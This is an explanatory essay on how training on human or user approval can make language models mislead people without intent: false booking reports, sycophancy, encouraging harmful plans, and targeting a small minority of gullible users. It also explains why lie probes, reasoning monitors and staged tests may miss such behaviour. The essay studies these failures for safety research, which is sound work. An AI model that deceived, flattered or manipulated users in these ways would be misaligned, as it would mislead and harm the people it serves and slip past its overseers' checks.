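# Why methods that look for deliberate deception can miss manipulation learned from human approval

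## What deception detectors look for and how training on approval works

Approval training means rewarding an AI model for responses that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily, and on the whole it makes their systems more useful. But people sometimes approve of misleading answers because the answers are flattering or their mistakes are hard to spot. Rewarding approval then makes misleading answers more common, even if neither the developer nor the system aims to mislead anyone. The tools researchers have built to catch deliberate deception by AI systems mostly search for signs of intent, such as a plan or a statement that the system itself represents as false, so they may miss influence that isn't deliberate.

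Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant for a flight to New York. The booking software returns an error that the customer cannot see, and the assistant replies that the booking went through. The assistant might have a target for completed sales, register that the booking failed, and give the false reply so that the customer stops shopping around. This would be deliberate deception, in which a system represents a claim as false and makes it in order to cause a false belief. But the assistant could also learn to give the same reply without any such reasoning. Suppose it answered failed bookings in various ways during training, and customers gave a thumbs-down when it admitted an error and a thumbs-up when it reported success. Each round of training would then make reports of success more likely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll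 and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training with a language model playing the customers, and the trained assistant did come to report failed bookings as done.

### How RLHF works

The most common form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the same sequence of collecting ratings, training a reward model on them, and using it to update the language model.

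OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate responses, screened them with a test and gave them written instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the about 33,000 prompts in this stage produced a lot of data on which of two responses people prefer.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

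P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards mean raters split evenly, and a gap of 1 means about 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring response.

The last step changes the policy, which is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. No person rates responses at this stage. The developer also subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut that pursues the same objective by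 training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Truth affects this procedure only through the raters' judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what approval the reward model predicts. The policy update uses only the prediction. The three often agree, and InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. But where raters are wrong or easily pleased, the reward model learns their errors along with their sound judgements. OpenAI left some room for this by putting helpfulness to the user first in training when its criteria conflicted. It asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

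### Feedback from users

Annotator feedback comes from paid evaluators such as these contractors. User feedback comes from the people who use the system, typically as a thumbs-up or another reaction to a message. User feedback costs the developer nothing, and it avoids the risk that an annotator will misjudge what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and counted every reply without a heart as a negative. They used these examples to train a reward model that estimated the probability that a given reply, in a given conversation, would get a heart, whereas contractors compare two answers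 to the same question. The team then trained the policy on this score together with two conventional reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and varied how much the hearts counted.

People often give a heart when they are saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When training put the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had given no sign of leaving. This harmless case is useful because nobody would be tempted to explain it as a scheme. Training made the word more common because it was associated with hearts. Han and colleagues also report that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which matters more for misleading answers.

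User feedback also differs from annotator feedback in that users rate answers that confirm or contradict their own opinions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that ratings by the prompt's author will produce more sycophancy (agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of accuracy or good advice) than ratings by an independent person. A rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Because the rater wrote the prompt, clues in it can also predict what that rater will approve of, so a policy can in principle learn to treat different users differently.

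### Selection without a plan

The effect of all this on a policy can be worked out by hand in a small case. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that does best when training rewards r and penalises drift from the starting model:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a response, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The sign ∝ means that rescaling the right-hand sides to add up to 1 gives the new probabilities. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

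Let the starting model have two possible answers to a question. It gives an accurate answer with probability 0.95 and a flattering one with probability 0.05. The reward model scores the accurate answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8, and β is 0.05. Then:

- accurate: 0.95 × exp(0.6/0.05) = 0.95 × exp(12) ≈ 155,000
- flattering: 0.05 × exp(0.8/0.05) = 0.05 × exp(16) ≈ 444,000

The flattering answer's share of the total is 444,000 out of 599,000, or about 74 per cent, up from 5 per cent at the start. The calculation uses two starting probabilities, two rewards and a penalty. None of them represents deceiving anyone or what the user will come to believe. The increase is an example of selection pressure, the tendency of training, or of choosing between model versions, to make rewarded behaviour more common whether or not anything in the model aims at the reward.

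A slight bias among raters can produce these numbers if the penalty for drift is weak. A gap of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale means that raters prefer the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time. With that gap, the trained model gives the flattering answer only 28 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, but more than 99 per cent of the time if β is 0.02. The direction of the effect depends on which answer raters prefer. If the two rewards are swapped, so that raters slightly favour accuracy, the same training at β = 0.05 reduces flattery to about 0.1 per cent.

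Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes any trait of a response more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the formula's exponential factor among the starting model's responses. When the optimisation is gentle, the trait becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it. When the optimisation is strong, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make flattery more common even if corrections score higher on average. The researchers also used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to factual questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief. The agreeing answers had the higher average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, which is a large share for questions with known right answers.

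The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose the developer draws several answers to each question from the starting model and shows the user the one with the highest score. The user then sees the flattering answer whenever it is among the draws, which happens 18.5 per cent of the time with four draws and 75 per cent with 27. The model's weights never change, so the increase cannot come from a goal the model has learned.

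The formula assumes that training can make each response more or less likely independently, but real training adjusts parameters that all responses share. The formula doesn't rule out that a network trained on approval could develop an internal representation of pleasing people and use it as a goal. Misleading answers can therefore become more common without a plan, but the increase alone doesn't show that there is no plan.

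Selection also operates on whole models. Developers usually prepare several candidate versions and try them on a small share of users before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that proved markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, which likely contributed. In a separate decision, OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it, although some expert testers had found that its behaviour felt slightly off. Han and colleagues recommend a formal version of this step, in which a developer holds back any model with a lower predicted rate of hearts, alongside other checks on factuality and safety. In their data, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. If users like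 flattery, a developer who keeps the best-liked version each time will tend to keep the more flattering ones, even if no version ever had approval as a training reward. Examining the model's internals would not reveal this selection, because it happens in the release decision.

### What the detectors assume

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was also on the InstructGPT team, gave an early statement of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes two kinds of system. The first optimises what people can measure. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, so trial and error improves persuasion much faster and can produce manipulation that nobody designed. The second kind seeks influence for its own sake. It would do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence, and it would game any test of whether it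 seems nice. A system of the first kind has no such reason to behave differently under test. Christiano doubts that there is a clean line between the two, and a real system could have something of both.

The main detectors of deliberate deception are better suited to the influence-seeking case. Each is based on the assumption that there is something specific to find.

A probe for lying is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as "this statement is false". This method relies on the model representing a claim as false while making it, in much the same form as in the probe's training examples. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did no better than chance at detecting errors from models trained with ordinary RLHF.

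Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, either a person or a second model, can search that text for an intention to mislead. This depends on the model having such an intention and expressing it readably in the text. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad, they found some reasoning that looked strategic, but mostly justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

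In a staged test, an evaluator gives the model a goal and a situation in which deceiving someone would help achieve it, sometimes with hints that nobody is watching, and records what the model does. This method assumes that the model deceives when doing so helps it reach its goal, so a tempting situation will reveal deception that an ordinary one does not. If the model learned a misleading habit from human approval, the temptation may not affect that habit, and the test may not resemble the conversations in which it formed.

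Some of these assumptions can still hold when the misleading behavior comes from approval training. The booking assistant has the error message in its context, so it may well represent the booking as failed while reporting success. A good lie probe could then detect the mismatch, even if the assistant has no plan. Flattery and omission are harder to detect because they don't require false statements. An assistant can badly mislead a user by praising the sound parts of a weak business plan and leaving out the main risk, even if every sentence it writes is true.

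## Theory: manipulation without an intention to manipulate

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. The answer partly determines whether an assistant has manipulated someone when it praises their weak business plan and omits the main risk. It also affects how researchers would test a system. If manipulation requires an intention, an auditor has to find one in the model or in the people who built it. Otherwise, the auditor can start from the effect on the person and work back to how the system came to behave that way.

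### Whether manipulation requires an intention

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them raises its reward during training. It has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Harm is the hardest of the four to define, because people disagree about which changes in a person's beliefs are bad for that person.

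This definition of intent concerns how a system behaves. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts it and describes it as agnostic about the computation inside the system. An assistant that found a new way to flatter users whenever the old way stopped working would show intent in this sense, even if nobody could find a plan in its activations.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate without intending to, because training may reward a kind of manipulation that the model never learns, for instance if it had too little data. Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, so including it makes the definition hard to apply. But without it the definition covers too much. A model in training tries some responses more or less at random, and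 one of them might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. It would be odd to call this manipulation if the model never did it again.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues against making intention a requirement for manipulation. He criticises the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator intends to make someone believe, want or feel something inappropriate. This view covers a scammer who poses as a relative to ask for money, but not a website owner who uses software to test several designs and automatically keep whichever sells most. The winning design may mislead customers even though the owner never intended to trick anyone. The trickery view also misses manipulation by an AI system that has no intentions.

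Klenk instead proposes indifference as the criterion, so that influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. Nobody needs to have the first aim in mind, because it can be a function. A button that offers the next video, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The business-plan assistant does badly on this comparison, because it omitted the main risk after people had rewarded praise, and an assistant built to show people the relevant considerations would have mentioned that risk.

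Defenders of the intention requirement can point out that much influence is innocent. A tall man may intimidate people without meaning to. A maths program should change what pupils believe, and a doctor who relies on an outdated textbook may mislead hundreds of patients. The doctor can say the same words as a fraud selling a useless treatment and cause the same false belief. The difference seems to lie in what each was trying to do, and if intention is ignored, the doctor's honest error seems to count as manipulation.

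Klenk excludes purely accidental influence, which deals with some of these cases. But he acknowledges a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative on his view. Raters' preferences may also have shaped the form of a language model's correct answer to a chemistry question, and putting that answer in the same category as flattery would be unhelpful.

Intention also matters in practice because it helps predict what a system will do next, and therefore which safeguards it needs. If a developer blocks one misleading phrase, a system that aims to create a false belief will look for another way to create it, while a system with a fixed habit won't.

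These arguments show that intention matters for blame and prediction, but not that everything unintended is honest error. The doctor's mistakes don't tend to please patients, and feedback from patients who fail to recover would reduce them. A booking assistant trained on customers' ratings tends to make mistakes that customers like to hear, and more training of the same kind makes those mistakes more common. A good definition should distinguish this assistant from the doctor even if neither intends to mislead.

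### Deception as a function

Biologists have a similar problem, because animals deceive one another without anything like a human intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that an animal signal is often better understood as a way to manipulate the receiver than as a way to share information.

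The philosopher Brian Skyrms made this kind of idea precise in 2010, using games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. The information that a signal m carries about a state q depends on how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q))

Suppose customers think a booking has a 10 per cent chance of having failed, and reading "your flight is booked" lowers this to 1 per cent. If the booking has failed, the message carries log₂(0.01/0.10), or roughly −3.3 bits, of information about the true state. The negative sign means that the message has moved customers away from the truth, which Skyrms calls misinformation. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) discusses a reconstruction in which a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and senders systematically gain from its use while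 receivers lose.

The conditions about gain and loss are meant to separate deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte think these conditions exclude real cases of deception, and replace them with a condition about function. On their account, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone else. A trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why selection preserved it. The firefly's flash is deceptive because earlier females got food by misleading males with it. An animal that confuses a predator once by chance isn't deceptive.

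Several papers on AI have adopted similar definitions to avoid the question of whether models have intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) requires the false signal to benefit the AI system, to exclude mere errors. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and doesn't strictly require the system to have the goal of causing them. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intention out, because researchers haven't settled whether attributing it to language models is useful.

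The functional account applies fairly well to trained models. It requires a process that keeps or discards behaviours because of their effects, and training on approval is such a process, with reward in place of reproductive success. It is harder to determine whether a given behaviour persists because it misleads people or for some other reason.

Approval training can reward a behaviour because it misleads users or for other reasons. The booking assistant's false reports earned a thumbs-up because customers believed them, whereas the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot earned hearts without causing any false belief. A user may reward flattery because it convinces her that her plan is good, or because she enjoys it. A developer could investigate this by showing raters the same answers along with the facts that the answers got wrong or left out. If approval disappears once raters know the facts, the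 flattery was earning its reward by misleading them. If they still prefer the praise, any false belief is a by-product, and the praise isn't deceptive on the functional account, even if it does a lot of harm.

On this account, the function of a behaviour depends on its history, so examining a model alone cannot show whether its behaviour has the function of misleading. One model might exaggerate because raters rewarded exaggeration, and another because it imitated exaggeration in text from the internet, which Carroll and colleagues list as a separate source of manipulative behaviour. The two models could in principle have identical weights, and then no probe could distinguish them, even though only the first model's exaggeration would have the function of misleading. Evidence about function has to come from training records, or from experiments that change the reward and retrain the model.

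Philosophers have also objected that functional theories cover too much. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues, against Skyrms in particular, that they classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. In his analysis, sender and receiver jointly manage a channel of communication, and each wants to limit a different kind of distortion. A short summary is a rough parallel, since it leaves things out and may give a slightly wrong impression even when writer and reader both prefer it to the full document. *Deception as mimicry* refines Artiga and Paternotte's theory in reply to other objections, and attributes some of the trouble to the field's reliance on signalling games. This dispute matters for chatbots because every answer is selective, and an answer that moves someone away from the truth on some point isn't deceptive for that reason alone.

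### Incentives and intentions in causal diagrams

Other researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses diagrams in which squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what the agent is trying to maximise, and circles for other facts about the world. Arrows show what affects what.

A diagram of approval training needs only three shapes: a square for the assistant's reply, a circle for what the user comes to believe, and a diamond for her rating. One arrow runs from the reply to the belief and another from the belief to the rating, so the reply can raise the rating by changing the belief. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, and others had earlier used paths of this kind to identify what they call an instrumental control incentive, which in this case is an incentive to control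 what the user believes.

The definition of intention adds a test. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure of getting the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If he were sure that the car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that it would burn. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome O if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

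E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O fixed as π would have made it]

where U is what the agent maximises and E is the expected value. The full definition also requires O to belong to a minimal set of such outcomes, so that side effects don't count.

Suppose approval training has given an assistant a simple habit of praising anything users describe as their own work. Training rewarded the habit because praise made users think well of their plans, and users who thought well of their plans gave high ratings. We can test for intention by supposing that the user will believe her plan is sound whatever the assistant replies. An agent that praised plans in order to produce this belief would no longer have a reason to do so. The habit would continue, because it depends only on whether the user described the work as her own. So the assistant doesn't intend to influence the user's belief, even though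 training rewarded it for doing so. A real test would also have to control for other ways praise can raise ratings, since people reward a pleasant tone whatever they believe.

Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an agent behaved this way. Researchers trained it to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Training had rewarded getting the coin, but getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what the agent did. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course to collect them. Both agents had the same reward, so whether they intended to get the coin depended on how much its position varied in training.

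The paper also proves that if an agent intends an outcome, its own picture of the world must contain a path from its decision through that outcome to its objective. But such a path shows only that the agent could intend the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system can keep a user watching either by matching her tastes or by showing her addictive content. Both policies earn the full reward, and the diagram is the same whichever one the system has learned.

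Nobody can determine with confidence how a language model represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They show that this matches the original definition for an agent that always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by it. Language models meet these conditions only roughly. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change in advice is some evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

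The same test gave a doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A more likely explanation is that naming the explosive in English triggered a trained refusal. A test for an intention to flatter would face the same problem, because telling a model that the user is already convinced of her plan also changes the prompt, and the new wording may trigger some other learned behavior.

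### Four cases for a detector

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception using causal diagrams. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe the claim. Systems trained on approval can mislead people without meeting all three conditions. The table separates four cases by what the model represents and what it aims at.

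| Case | Example | What could exist inside the model for a detector to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | The assistant registers that a booking failed and reports success so that the customer will stop shopping around. | A representation of the claim as false, and a representation of the customer's belief that affects the choice of reply |
| Known falsehood | The assistant registers that the booking failed and reports success out of habit, because customers rewarded such reports. | A representation of the claim as false |
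| Untracked claim | The assistant assures a user that a supplement works, and nothing in it represents whether the supplement works. | Perhaps a representation of what the user thinks or would like to hear |
| Selective truth | The assistant praises the sound parts of a business plan and leaves out the main risk. | Perhaps a representation of the omitted risk, while everything it writes registers as true |

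Whether a known falsehood is deliberate deception depends on how the false belief it causes relates to the model's aims. Suppose the booking assistant plans to get a thumbs-up and represents the customer's false belief as the way to get it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the false belief, because agents intend the means to their ends. If the assistant only repeats wording that training reinforced, the false belief is like Alice's car. A lie probe could in principle detect the known falsehood in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find a representation of the customer's belief in the model, change it and see whether the reply changed too.

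If a model doesn't track whether a claim is true, a detector can't find a mismatch between the model's internal representation of the truth and its output. Klenk compares generative AI to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. A detector might still find that the model has no settled representation of the answer, or that its reply follows the user's stated opinion too closely, but neither is specific to misleading answers. A model may also be uncertain when it makes an honest guess, and it needs to represent the user's opinion to correct it.

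When a model misleads by choosing which true facts to mention, a lie probe has no false statement to detect. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes. A researcher might look for relevant facts that a model represents and doesn't mention, but every answer leaves out almost everything the model represents. A selection is misleading when it depends on something other than relevance, such as the user's existing opinion, and a researcher can't see that pattern in a single answer.

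### Selective truth and a perfectly rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether true statements can do much damage to someone who reasons well. They used a mathematical model of a user who always updates her beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

The conversation concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but the user starts out only 50 per cent confident of it. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current beliefs, so if she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot then privately draws two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards safety and a 40 per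 cent chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. The chatbot reports one of the facts, and the user updates her beliefs, assuming the chatbot picked it at random.

An impartial chatbot picks which fact to report at random. A truthful sycophant reports a fact that supports what the user has just said whenever it has one. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of replies that were sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted "catastrophic delusional spirals", conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood.

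The reason such a chatbot can do harm shows up in a short calculation. Each fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts pointing towards danger than towards safety. An impartial chatbot reports a danger fact 40 per cent of the time, whatever she believes. Suppose instead that every reply is sycophantic. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can report a danger fact unless both facts point towards safety, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If she says that they are safe, it reports a danger fact only when both facts point that way, with probability 0.4², or 0.16. If q is her confidence in the falsehood, then

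P(next fact points towards danger) = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this comes to 0.40, the same as for the impartial chatbot. At q = 0.9 it is 0.59. Once q is above about 0.71, the next fact is more likely than not to push her further from the truth. A user who starts undecided passes that point once she has heard three more danger facts than safety facts, which easily happens by chance. With these numbers, if the conversation could go on for ever, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent confident of the falsehood at some point, compared with 0.8 per cent for the impartial chatbot. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers both figures somewhat. The chatbot also makes users who lean towards the truth more confident, so it pushes users' beliefs apart without favouring either side.

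In the simulations, the truthful sycophant caused fewer spirals than a sycophant that could also invent facts. But it caused significantly more spirals than the impartial chatbot did, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues stress that the chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer. Formally, it does have an aim concerning her beliefs, because it chooses the reply that most increases her confidence in what she has just said. But both facts are equally strong, so a chatbot with the simple rule "mention a fact that agrees with the user if you have one" would make the same choices. It wouldn't need to represent her beliefs or plan beyond the current reply. Her beliefs drift because each reply affects the opinion she states next, which in turn shapes the chatbot's next reply.

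The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. This made spirals much rarer. With a chatbot that could invent facts, spirals became less common again once at least 60 per cent of its replies were sycophantic, because she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting it. With a truthful sycophant, they stayed significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20 per cent of replies were sycophantic. The truthful sycophant caused more spirals in the warned user than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder for her to notice when the chatbot is selecting real facts. An auditor who checks each statement in a transcript would have the same difficulty, and would need to know which facts the chatbot had available and left out.

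The model shows that selective truth can mislead a careful reasoner, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That holds only within the model's assumptions, because a real person, unlike the simulated user, can consult another source or end the conversation.

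### The European Union's prohibition

Intention is a legal question under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Franklin and colleagues discuss the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which covered subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The final Act of 2024 keeps both alternatives.

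The word "purposefully" is hard to reconcile with the reference to effects. If it requires somebody to have had a purpose, the prohibition may not cover a habit that a model learned from users' ratings, whatever the habit's effects. Franklin and colleagues instead interpret the word using Carroll and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent, so a systematic pattern of manipulation counts as purposeful but a random lapse doesn't. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also treat intention as unnecessary, because the Article covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour.

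The harm condition is much more restrictive. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Under the final text, this must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. Flattery that merely pleases a user doesn't meet this condition, but it might if it led her to put her savings into a failing business. A regulator would then have to show what she would have decided without the flattery, which an examination of the model's internals can't establish.

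## Training experiments: what models learn when approval is rewarded

The function of a model's habit depends on how training shaped it, and researchers control the training in these experiments. They choose what to reward, train a model, and compare it with the version they started from. If the model misleads people more after training, and the researchers neither asked it to nor showed it how, the reward is the most likely cause. How far the result applies to real chatbots depends mainly on who gave the ratings and what information they had.

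### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues used feedback from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Ordinary RLHF relies on comparisons between answers to the same question, which users rarely make, so the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model went on to the next round.

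Language models played the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so in three of the four settings, but it wasn't realistic enough in the fourth, so OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings there. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting situations for the conversations, which were one or two steps long.

In the therapy setting, users told the chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or attacking someone, and rated it highly if it supported them. After training, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences and encouraged these users, sometimes with practical advice. In the political setting, the chatbot could infer a user's opinion from the wording of the question. It was fairly sycophantic before training, and afterward it strongly agreed with even the most extreme views.

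Users in the advice setting were undecided about doing something risky, such as smoking for the first time. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead far more often.

In the booking setting, the model learned three tactics. It sometimes reported a failed booking as done. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked the customer for more details, or it made her doubt whether to travel, for instance by asking if she was sure about New York in this weather.

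All this took only a few rounds of training. KTO can only reinforce replies the model happens to produce, and has no special way to search for manipulative strategies. The starting model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Small differences between its acceptable replies seem to have been enough for the ratings to push it towards harmful ones. The researchers found similar behaviour with another training method, and with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

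### When only a few users reward harm

Most people wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Most now rewarded good advice, but the others, whom the researchers call gameable, still rewarded encouragement. The opening text described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

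Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly. This also happened when the text identifying the gameable users didn't mention gullibility.

The formula for the best policy, given earlier, helps to explain how such a small minority can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, so the probability of a reply doesn't depend on how common the prompt is. KTO optimises a somewhat different quantity, but in either case a policy that can distinguish two kinds of user gets the highest reward by giving each kind the replies they favour. Learning should be slower when gameable users are rarer, because the model sees fewer examples of them, but the researchers saw little sign of the effect weakening as their share fell.

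This makes the behaviour hard to find. If the model misleads only gameable users, and misleads all of them, its average rate of harmful replies rises by just two percentage points. A test won't detect the change if its prompts contain none of the relevant cues, and these models did score much as before on standard tests of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a trigger. In this case the ratings, rather than an attacker, determined which descriptions of users became triggers. The model only has to associate certain descriptions with replies that earned good ratings. It may not represent these users as easy targets, although some of its written reasoning reads that way.

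### Filtering out the lies

An obvious remedy is to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones. They tried versions that gave it a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and another that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

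In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. A customer who has lost interest in a trip isn't annoyed that the booking failed, and the filter was worse at recognising this tactic as harmful than lying.

Training alone could have produced the switch, even though it looks like the work of an agent that wanted a good rating and found another way to get one. Once the filter had removed the false reports, the remaining well-rated conversations included some in which the model had put the customer off, so each round of training made that tactic more common. In that case, the search for a new tactic happened during training, and the finished model may have only the resulting habit. So if a developer blocks one tactic and retrains the model, an auditor who then sees a new tactic can't infer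 intent from the change.

The filter also made the behaviour harder for a lie probe to detect, because asking about the weather in New York, unlike falsely reporting a booking, involves no false statement.

In the therapy and political settings, filtering with GPT-4o-mini did remove much of the problematic behaviour from the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that were left. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the total.

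The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They add that an experiment on real people would have been very expensive and ethically questionable.

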